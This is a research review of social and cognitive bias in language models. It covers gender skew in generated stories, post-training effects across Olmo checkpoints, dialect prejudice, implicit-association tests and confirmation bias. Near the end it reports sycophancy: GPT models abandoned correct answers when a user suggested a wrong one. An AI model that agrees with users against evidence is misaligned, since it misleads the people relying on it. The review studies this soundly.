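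That conclusion depends on treating how often a model chooses one of two people as its estimate of the share of women in an occupation. About 87% of American nurses and 22% of surgeons are women. If a nurse and a surgeon are equally likely to be the one who was late, "she" refers to the nurse 80% of the time. Someone trying to be right as often as possible would therefore answer "the nurse" every time, and a researcher would count that 100% as amplification even though the person's beliefs were accurate. Kotek and colleagues' models gave the same answer in all three attempts 90% of the time, which suggests that they usually chose the more likely option. The models' answers were still flawed, because the sentences were ambiguous and their answers mentioned this only 5% of the time.

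### Mirrors or amplifiers?

In a July 2026 commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues call models "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias". They write that studies typically find effects larger than those in the training data and in the people who produced it. They cite five studies for this, but none appears to measure a training corpus.

Four of the five studies use people as the standard of comparison. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied judgements about speakers of African American English, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the models' stereotypes as more negative than anything people now say willingly. Steven Lehr and colleagues examined judgements of character from faces in one study and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour, in another. The dissonance study tested GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not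 published, so outsiders could not have compared the model with its corpus. The fifth study, by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), examined generated images, and Seshadri and colleagues cite it as an example of measuring amplification against real-world statistics.

The last of the four studies, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), is the most recent large comparison of moral judgements. It tested whether models share people's omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. The first of its four experiments compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans, and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. According to 404 Media, the researchers tested four models and also used everyday problems of the kind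 that people post on Reddit, about roommates or the family dog.

The models also had a bias towards answering "no", which the human participants did not share. This is easy to confuse with the first bias, since "no" often means doing nothing. Researchers can separate the two by also asking the question the other way round, so that "yes" means doing nothing. Suppose a model endorses inaction 90% of the time when that answer is "no" and 60% when it is "yes". It favours inaction 75% of the time on average, and the wording moves the result by 15 points either way. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning as chatbots and traced the biases to that fine-tuning. Since the bias towards "no" came from fine-tuning and was absent in people, it neither reflects nor amplifies a human bias.

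Comparing a model with people can show that it is more biased than the participants in a study, but not that it is more biased than its corpus, because the participants did not write the corpus. Web text includes old books and anonymous posts, and people may write things in it that they would not tell a researcher. A model that copied such text exactly would therefore seem to amplify bias when compared with survey responses.

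The claim that models amplify bias is therefore too general for the evidence. Sampling at a low temperature does amplify a skew, and the base version of OLMo 7B probably did too. But the Instruct version reversed much of the skew in Dolma, and Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced the skew in its training captions once the comparison was fair. Marin-Llobet and colleagues have better support for their practical conclusion that cleaner data would not be enough, because post-training can introduce biases whether or not the model amplifies those in its corpus.

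### Surveys and films

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model outputs with two human baselines. The researchers asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They then asked eight models the same question, and separately asked the models to write material such as film and podcast scripts about a person in each role.

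When the researchers asked directly, the models' answers agreed fairly well with the local survey. Across five general-purpose models, those answers implied that men perform the average role 44% of the time, but in the scripts 66% of the main characters were men. For cooks, men's share rose from 16% in the direct answers to 79% in the scripts. In studies of film and television, about 75% of characters are men. The scripts therefore exaggerate men's role compared with what people in the survey believe, but understate it compared with film and television.

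Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the media in their training data. The result for UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model, supports this explanation. Its developers fine-tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, and it was the only model that shifted towards women in the scripts. But film and television are only a stand-in for the training corpora, whose contents the study did not count.

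The comparison has other weak points. The 44% comes from answers given in words, which the researchers converted to percentages by assuming, for example, that "most often men" means 75%. They also generated the scripts at a temperature of 0.3. If a model gave a male main character a probability of 55%, and the choice depended on a single token, that setting would raise the share to 66%. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because a low temperature would also make roles that lean towards women even more female, whereas men's share in the scripts exceeded the survey figure for 19 of the 22 roles.

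Testing only in English would have missed most of the shift towards men in India, Kenya and Nigeria. With English prompts, the shift was small and not statistically significant. It was about twice as large in Swahili and four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, while Hausa showed no effect.

Kazemi and colleagues also tried to correct the scripts with an instruction to represent genders in a balanced way. Nearly all the models then overshot the survey figures in favour of women. For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. An instruction that brings a model closer to one baseline can thus move it further from another. The researchers leave the choice of target to policymakers, the people who deploy the models and the communities affected.

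### Noise in bias scores

A difference between two scores means little unless it is larger than irrelevant changes would produce. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) measured the effect of such changes on tests that compare a model's bias in different languages. Kumar gave ten open models 362 English test items and machine translations of them into seven languages. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and the score is 0.5 if the model assigns them equal probability. To measure how much the score changes when the language stays the same, Kumar also reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back.

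Every model scored highest in English. The average score ranged from 0.536 in English down to 0.505 in Swahili. Rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by 0.008. The drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than that, but the 0.007 drop for Spanish was not. Within individual models, only 28 of the 70 differences between English and another language were statistically significant.

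Even the clear drops do not show that the models are less biased in those languages. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on each of two English items, and 0.8 and 0.2 on their translations. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the unbiased score, although the model's preferences are stronger in translation. Kumar found signs of a similar effect. Scores on individual items were as far from 0.5 in translation as in English, but a model's score on an English item poorly predicted its score on the translation (a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for a rewording).

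Small tests also miss real differences. When Kumar artificially raised one model's scores by 0.02, the procedure detected the change in only 19% of runs. Reliably detecting a difference that small would require about 850 items per language. Blodgett and colleagues, whom Kumar cites, also found in 2021 that many items in the standard tests do not clearly express a stereotype.

Studies of amplification need the same kind of check, because they subtract one noisy number from another. Gupta and Brown tried five wordings of each prompt and found an average standard deviation of 10 to 13 points across them. But with only 20 images per wording, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split occupation, so much of that variation may not come from the wording. Wording still mattered when Seshadri and colleagues used 500 images per prompt. "A portrait photo of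 an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Before they matched captions, their four prompts gave amplification estimates between 10.2 and 17.6 points for the same model and corpus.

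## What post-training removes, hides or reverses

Post-training raised the share of women in OLMo 7B's responses well above the share in its corpus, but it left the smallest OLMo 2 model's score for stereotyped sentences at 59.7%. Both results can be true because a model can become "less biased" in several ways, and most tests detect only some of them.

### Outcomes that look alike

Suppose women are 20% of the engineers and 90% of the nurses in a base model's stories. After post-training, a tester asks whether engineers are usually men, and the assistant replies that people of any gender can be engineers. It could give that reply in any of the cases below.

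| What post-training did | Women among engineers in stories | Women among nurses in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Changed only the answers to direct questions | 20% | 90% |
| Removed the link between job and gender | 50% | 50% |
| Made every character likelier to be a woman | 50% | 97% |
| Inverted the link | 80% | 10% |

Reading stories about engineers would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because removing the link and making every character likelier to be a woman both give 50%. The tester needs several occupations, including some in which women were already the majority. She can then convert the shares to log-odds and fit a line:

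log-odds after = a + b × log-odds before.

The constant a measures an overall shift towards one gender, and the slope b measures how much of the original association is left. If post-training removed the association, b is 0. If it only made women more likely everywhere, b is 1 and a is positive. If it reversed the association, b is negative. If it hid the association, b is near 0 in answers to direct questions but near 1 in stories.

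Post-training can also push a model's outputs past the reference distribution without removing the underlying stereotype. Suppose women are 30% of working engineers, and post-training raises their share of the engineers in a model's stories from 20% to 50%. The stories now overrepresent women relative to the labour statistics, but the model may still associate women much more strongly with nursing than with engineering.

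Evidence from inside the model can also help show whether post-training removed an association or hid it. Yahia and colleagues, for example, transplanted internal states between base models and assistants. Another option is to train the assistant briefly on unrelated text. If the old association returns quickly, post-training probably hid it.

### Four checkpoints of one model

The most detailed before-and-after evidence comes from *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, October 2026). The study tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 before post-training and after each of its three post-training stages. At each of these four checkpoints, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.

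The prompts stated the person's gender for half of the 19,200 stories. For the other half, the model had to choose the gender, and a second language model identified it from the text. This second model was right 90.5% of the time when tested on stories with a stated gender.

The table shows the odds of a female character as a ratio to the base model's odds. The last two columns apply those ratios to two invented starting points.

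| Checkpoint | Odds relative to the base model | 95% interval | If women were 50% at the start | If women were 1% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 2.3% |
| Preference pairs | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 3.1% |

Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady increase with each stage, but the increases after the first may be partly noise. The intervals overlap widely, and each compares a checkpoint with the base model rather than with the previous stage.

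Differences in prompt wording also weaken the comparison with the base model. The base model received a text to continue, ending in words such as "The engineer is", while the other checkpoints received an instruction, so the ratio of 2.31 combines the effects of training and wording. The three later checkpoints shared the same prompts, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 from the first to the last. Preference training can easily produce changes of this size. By the reward arithmetic for β = 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.2 if raters chose the woman's story 50.5% of the time.

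Occupation mattered far more than any stage of training. The odds of the person being a woman were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Women exceeded their share of the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap widened with post-training. Carpenters and mechanics still remained the least likely to be women. Post-training seems to have raised the odds of a woman across occupations while leaving much of the association between gender and occupation in place. The published regression can't measure exactly how much remains, because it assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every occupation, which amounts to fixing b at 1.

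Among stories with a stated gender, the base model's stories about women were more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training increased variety much more for stories about men than for stories about women. Going by the published coefficients, stories about women ended up about half a standard deviation less varied. A model can write about women more often and still write more uniform stories about them.

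### Where the extra women came from

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause of the shift in the roughly 2.1 million example conversations used in the first stage of post-training. Female words such as "she" and "mother" appeared 2.41 million times and male words 2.24 million times, a surplus of 7.7%. Mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly associated with men. The researchers concluded that neither pattern could explain the shift.

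The audit doesn't rule out the fine-tuning data as the cause, although the 7.7% surplus of female words does look too small. That surplus is measured against an even split, but a change in the model depends on how the fine-tuning text differs from the pretraining text. If female words were only 40% of the gendered words in pretraining, moving to the fine-tuning mix would raise their odds by a factor of 1.6. The occupation labels also come from users' requests, while fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the answers. Counting the women among the fictional characters in those answers would be more informative.

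The base model's results also need explaining. In a preliminary check of 84 occupations, it wrote a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of them. The earlier OLMo 7B, tested by Thaler and colleagues, instead wrote a smaller share of women than its corpus contained.

The most obvious possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The Olmo 3 prompt included a promise to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)" and to cover the person's background, aspirations and challenges. On the web, such an introduction may often precede a profile of someone whose gender is part of the story, such as a woman who succeeded in a male-dominated trade. The OLMo 7B prompts included openings like "On a typical day, the engineer", which do not mention gender.

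Temperature also contributed. Based on the published odds ratio, lowering it from 1 to 0.2 multiplied the odds of a female character by about 2.6, averaged over the checkpoints. Low temperatures mostly enlarge an existing lean, so temperature probably doesn't explain where the lean came from. Olmo 3 also learned from newer text, some of which may have come from assistants that already favoured female characters. The two studies also used different baselines, labour statistics in one and a corpus in the other. Both models are public, so researchers could swap the prompts to find out how much the wording matters.

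### Associations that direct questions miss

The best-known evidence of concealment concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners judge recorded speakers of two languages or dialects. They gave models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to predict the speakers' traits, without mentioning race. In one setting, the standard texts were translations of the dialect texts, so a difference in meaning could not explain a difference in judgement (described in an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, 2024).

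Hofmann and colleagues tested RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. When asked about Black people, the models produced words such as "brilliant" and "ambitious", the journalist Sujata Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*. For speakers of African American English, they produced words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive". The researchers found these covert stereotypes more negative than any that experiments had recorded from people. According to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, human oversight had curbed the overt racism but had no effect on the dialect bias.

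The phrase "Black people" and a passage of dialect are different inputs, so developers may have corrected the response to one and never dealt with the other, rather than hiding a single association. The dialect also has low social prestige, so the test does not separate the effect of race from that of prestige. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a newer experiment designed to separate them by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models judged 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning, making more than 500,000 scored judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. These models also associated dialects with stereotypes.

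Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, started from a model that passed the usual tests. When questions about social groups lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The researchers then gave eight models a word test based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly people pair groups with attributes. The models had to assign each word on a list to one of two labels, such as "girl" and "boy". With labels s_a and s_b, and lists X_a and X_b of the words stereotypically linked to each, the score is

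bias = N(s_a, X_a) / [N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)] + N(s_b, X_b) / [N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)] − 1,

where N(s, X) is the number of words from list X that the model pairs with label s. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities or arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for the maximum score of 1. Averaged over the eight models, the scores were stereotyped for 19 of 21 topics.

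In a companion test, models had to make decisions. For example, a model might write profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The decisions were biased for 19 of 21 topics, though less strongly. The bias was much weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. GPT-4 answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100%.

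These tests show that the models retained the stereotypes, but they exaggerate how strongly. The models are told to choose between two labels, so a very slight leaning can push every answer the same way. A model also has to know a stereotype to recognise it, and Bai and colleagues do not think a score of zero is necessarily desirable. The main comparison did not include the models' base versions, so it cannot show whether post-training concealed an older association or strengthened it. Bai and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons between answers might strengthen such associations.

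When GPT-4's word-association score was one point higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.7 times as high, enough to move an even chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, which weakens the evidence, because having just paired Julia with weddings could have influenced the decision. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) also found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices when ten models made medical decisions.

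### Effort as a sign of bias

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted in 2026, tested five models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers told each model to categorise men's names under "career" and women's under "family" in one condition, and to do the reverse in the other. They looked for bias in the number of tokens the model used before sorting a name, whatever its answer, much as the IAT times people's responses. They ran ten such tests, with 12,920 requests for each of the three commercial models.

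OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more tokens when the instructions went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, with effects between 0.53 and 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotyped pairings on most of the race and gender tests.

The models also refused different requests. o3-mini mostly refused counter-stereotypical pairings (85% of its 761 refusals), while Claude mostly refused stereotypical ones (84% of 2,756). Lee and Lai attribute this difference to post-training, which is plausible but remains an inference without earlier checkpoints to compare.

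A higher token count is not necessarily a sign of prejudice. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. An odd instruction takes longer to check, and the extra tokens may reflect its conflict with ordinary usage. What the human version of the test measures is also disputed. Dolan (2026), on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports an analysis of about 109,000 sessions in which scores depended more on people's efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations.

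Studies also disagree about whether reasoning before answering reduces hidden bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, while Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025), Rajwal, Garg and colleagues found that reasoning lowered bias in some models and raised it in others. Bias in the written steps correlated only moderately with bias in the answers, usually below 0.6, so a developer who checked only the steps would miss some biased answers.

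### Girls who play football

Fulgu and Capraro looked for signs that post-training had pushed models past neutrality in *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024). They wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a primary-school child, with typical spelling mistakes. One sentence in each pair suggested a girl and the other a boy, for example by mentioning a doll or a Superman figure. They asked three OpenAI models ten times per sentence to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Their index runs from 0, if the answers always matched the stereotype, to 1, if they never did.

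| Model | Index for feminine sentences | Index for masculine sentences | Girls among all imagined writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, counting a non-binary writer as half a girl. GPT-3.5 attributed the sentence about wanting to be a firefighter to a girl every time. It did so in nine of ten cases even for a child who had drawn himself as a boy.

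Despite the clear asymmetry, all three models still followed the stereotype, choosing girls far more often for feminine sentences than for masculine ones. GPT-4o attributed three-quarters of the masculine sentences to boys. As in Olmo 3, the choices shifted towards women overall but kept the same order. Some of the asymmetry might even be accurate, if more girls like blue than boys like pink, but the study did not use sentences by real children, which would be needed to judge this.

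The researchers got more extreme results when they tested GPT-4 on moral dilemmas. They asked it to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Harassing a woman scored 1.0 in 50 attempts, harassing a man 3.3, and sacrificing one person's life 3.6. Abusing a woman also scored 1.0 and abusing a man 4.2, but torturing a woman scored 4.3. If the ratings reflected harm, torturing a woman would hardly score higher than harassing her. The pattern suggests that GPT-4 learned to react to certain words about violence against women. It did not appear when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank the acts directly.

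Fulgu and Capraro attribute these results to post-training, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes mentioned diversity when explaining its choices. They had no base model for comparison, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what caused that answer.

### Animals without a gender

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a line in which a talking animal says it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The continuations could be up to three sentences long, and the prompt did not mention children. The researchers classified the pronouns in 23,800 continuations about seven kinds of animal and compared them with responses from 1,327 people who had completed a nearly identical line. News reports on the paper in August 2026, such as Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, made the broader claim that models had nearly erased female characters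 from children's stories.

| Source | No gender given | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
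| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues say that models were six times less likely than people to imagine a female animal. But the people completed only the river version, in which the models imagined a female animal 2.8% of the time, so a fairer ratio is a little under five. The gap is still large, although the people were volunteers recruited by a data-journalism site and may not be typical.

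The paper suggests that developers use neutral language to avoid gender bias, and argues that this makes the bias worse. On average, the models wrote more neutral animals than people did, fewer female ones and about as many male ones. But the individual models don't fit the argument well. Olmo 3 was the most neutral, yet its gendered animals were female almost as often as people's, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and its gendered animals were almost all male. These figures don't show that neutral wording causes a lack of female characters, though it can make the lack harder to notice. Calling an animal "it" is also ordinary English, and because the study didn't include base models, it cannot separate the effects of post-training from the habits of the corpus.

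### Do different measures explain the disagreement?

Some researchers conclude that post-training hardly affects stereotypes. Besides the work on OLMo 2, the main example is *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model picked each occupation for "he" than for "she". For Mistral and Falcon models, the correlation across occupations between the base and instruction-tuned versions' results was above 0.98. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning does not substantially change a model's biases.

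A correlation alone cannot support that conclusion. If tuning cut the bias in every occupation by half, the correlation would still be exactly 1. The correlation can also stay high when post-training greatly raises the share of women across occupations. Suppose a base model makes women 5%, 20%, 50% and 90% of the characters in four occupations, and post-training multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by 3.14. The shares become 14%, 44%, 76% and 97%. The average rises from 41% to 58%, yet the shares before and after have a correlation of 0.96. Sivakumar and colleagues did notice a partial reduction in the bias, which the correlation does not reflect.

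The tests also measure different things. In the test with two occupations, the sentence already contains the pronoun, so a model that had begun to write more female characters would not necessarily score differently. CrowS-Pairs compares two finished sentences. If a model became more likely to use "she" everywhere, it would move towards the stereotype in some pairs and away from it in others, and the total could stay the same. Story prompts leave the gender open, so they detect a general shift towards female characters directly.

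Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using different measures. The best evidence is in the Olmo 3 stories, where a single set of outputs shows a large shift towards women while the occupational order persists. Standard scores may not be a good substitute for such stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of how a child's gender affects the stories that models write for them, cites earlier work that found no significant correlation between standard bias metrics and measures of long texts, including bedtime stories.

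But the choice of measure does not explain why the same model can favor women in one setting and men in another, because both studies identified gender in generated text. The Olmo 3 assistant that wrote about talking animals appears to be the last of the four checkpoints that Gadhia and colleagues tested. In most occupations, women appeared more often than their share of the workforce would predict, yet 78% of the animals given a gender were male. Finkley and colleagues suspected from the start that developers had worked on stories about people in various jobs but not on stories about animals. If so, post-training changed what the model writes in familiar situations and left its other defaults unchanged.

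Researchers could settle more of this by running sentence tests and story prompts about the same occupations on the public Olmo 3 checkpoints and estimating a and b for each. If b stayed near 1 in both while a rose in the stories, the measures alone would explain the disagreement. If b fell in the stories but not in the sentence tests, post-training would have changed what the model writes without removing the association.

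## Confirmation bias: four different things under one name

Confirmation bias is a term from psychology for the habit of favouring evidence for a belief one already holds. Writers on language models use it for four different things: one-sided argument in the training text, a model's failure to test its own guesses, a model's agreement with whatever the user thinks, and a network's training on its own predicted labels.

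### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter told each participant that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. To find the rule, participants proposed other triples and heard whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". The table shows what someone who made that guess would learn from three possible tests.

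| Test | Answer the guess predicts | Actual answer | What the person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | Yes | Yes | Nothing that separates the guess from the true rule |
| 1-2-3 | No | Yes | The guess is wrong |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | Nothing that separates the guess from the true rule |

The triple 8-10-12 is a confirming or "positive" test, because the guess predicts a yes. The other two are disconfirming or "negative" tests, because the guess predicts a no. Someone who proposes only positive tests will hear yes every time and may become certain of a wrong rule.

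*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Wason's results. Of 29 participants, six announced the correct rule on their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right the first time had run 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that positive tests are not in themselves a mistake. Suppose the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the true rule is "even numbers going up by two". The positive test 1-2-3 gets a "no", which refutes the guess, and no negative test could do that. In Wason's task, the usual guess is narrower than the rule, so positive tests cannot refute it. A count of positive tests is good evidence of bias only if the researcher knows how the guess relates to the true rule.

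### One-sided argument in the corpus

*Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) lists confirmation bias among the biases of training data. People seek out information that fits their beliefs, and a model that learns from their writing may reinforce particular views. Ferrara does not measure this effect, but the mechanism is plausible.

Suppose a corpus contains 500 essays for rent control and 500 against it, and each essay makes nine arguments for its own side and one for the other. An audit that only counted arguments on each side would find no skew, because each side has 5,000. But after the sentence "Rent control works", 90% of the arguments support rent control. A base model that matched the corpus perfectly would continue a user's text with the same 90% split, and would argue mostly against rent control if the text opened with the opposite claim.

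A person can write a one-sided essay without having confirmation bias. A barrister, for example, leaves out the other side's case on purpose. A model learns from the text whatever the writer's motive. If a model argues one-sidedly because of such essays, it has inherited the habit from its corpus.

### How models test their own guesses

The 2-4-6 task probably appears in models' training text, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. In each of 100 games, a model saw three items and had up to 20 turns to find the category they belonged to. The items came from a narrower category than the answer, such as three vertebrates when the answer was "animal". The model's first guess was therefore usually too narrow, and only a negative test, such as a triple of insects, could expose the error.

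The researchers tested 12 models. The most successful, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of its games, and 27% of its tests were positive. Among models that did not reason before answering, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models won 41% of its games. The small GPT-5-Nano won only 12%, even though it reasoned. In the published regression, the odds of winning are about a fifth as high when 70% of tests are positive as when 30% are. Another problem was proposing the wrong kind of rule. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, instead of their meaning.

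Jhaveri and colleagues kept the number triples but varied the rules, and gave models 45 turns. All 11 models ran more positive than negative tests, and they found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. The researchers then tried two instructions that help people. One was to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

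A model could perform better and still show more bias by this measure. With reasoning switched on, the open model Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Reasoning may have improved the model's guesses more than its tests.

Fine-tuning can also change the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the instruction about opposites. They then gave it math competition problems and told it whenever an answer was wrong. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the original model. The gain for the 32-billion-parameter version was small enough to be due to chance.

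*FALSIFYBENCH* and *Failing to Falsify* both use artificial games. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case from a more realistic research task. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulated some data and concluded that a hypothesis was false because no method exceeded 85% accuracy on the data. It mentioned that its simulated data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea for irrelevant reasons. The agent had reached 100% accuracy on an earlier version of the simulation. One case can't show how common such behaviour is.

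### Reasoning towards an answer

A model may also lean towards an answer before it writes out any reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this lean in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first computed the probability P that a model gave each of the n answers to a multiple-choice question without reasoning. They then measured the strength of the lean by the entropy

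H = −(1/log n) Σ P log P,

which is 0 when the model puts everything on one answer and 1 when it rates all answers equally. With five options, a model that gives one answer 90% and the others 2.5% each has an entropy of 0.29.

The researchers examined Mistral-7B most closely, on common-sense questions. When the model initially leaned strongly toward one answer, its reasoning was shorter, included fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and more often supported that answer. It tended to keep a strong lean after reasoning, even when the lean was wrong. The researchers also gave Mistral-7B reasoning from another model, OLMo 2, that supported a different answer from its own. Mistral-7B adopted the other answer in 83% of cases when its own lean was weak, but in only 51% when its lean was strong.

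Some of this behavior is rational. Suppose a question has two options, and a piece of reasoning is four times as likely to appear if the second option is right. Someone who starts out 90% sure of the first option should end up 69% sure and keep the answer. Someone who starts at 60% should fall to 27% and switch. Both give the evidence the same weight. To demonstrate bias, a researcher would have to show that a strong initial lean makes the reasoner give the evidence less weight, and the percentages above are not evidence of that.

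The lack of arguments against other options is better evidence, though easy questions may need less argument. Wan and colleagues report correlations, and they studied a single round of reasoning in models that were small even by 2025 standards. Models that reason at length and revise their answers might behave differently.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

It is hard to tell from a finished model whether such habits come from pretraining or later training. To separate the two, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Each score compares answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger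 the bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Models that shared a base model had more similar bias scores than models that shared a collection of example answers. We would expect the opposite if the example answers determined the biases. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by collection. Both scores are low, so neither grouping is tight, but grouping by base model also scored higher in six models that other people had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

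The pattern is clear in one of the 32 biases, people's tendency to judge a logically valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10. The direction of the bias depended on the base model with either dataset.

Before fine-tuning, however, both base models scored close to zero on the same bias. Fine-tuning made the bias appear, and the base model determined its direction, so "planted in pretraining" describes only part of the result. The two base models differ in size and architecture, so the experiment doesn't show that their corpora caused the difference. It also didn't include preference training.

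The experiment provides very little evidence about confirmation bias in particular, because average scores for the four combinations lay between −0.07 and 0.04, which is hardly any bias. The conclusion about pretraining concerns the whole profile of 32 biases and may not hold for confirmation bias.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The model supports the user's belief, whether or not it leans towards that belief itself. A model that argues for rent control when talking to supporters and against it when talking to opponents is sycophantic, but it has no settled view of its own to confirm.

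The two are easy to confuse in an experiment. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models answer questions about fictional people by searching small collections of documents. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The suggestion cut accuracy by 43.5 and 42.0 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6, but had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The GPT models' searches turned up contrary documents much less often. The reason may be partly mechanical, since a keyword search for the suggested name mostly returns documents that contain it.

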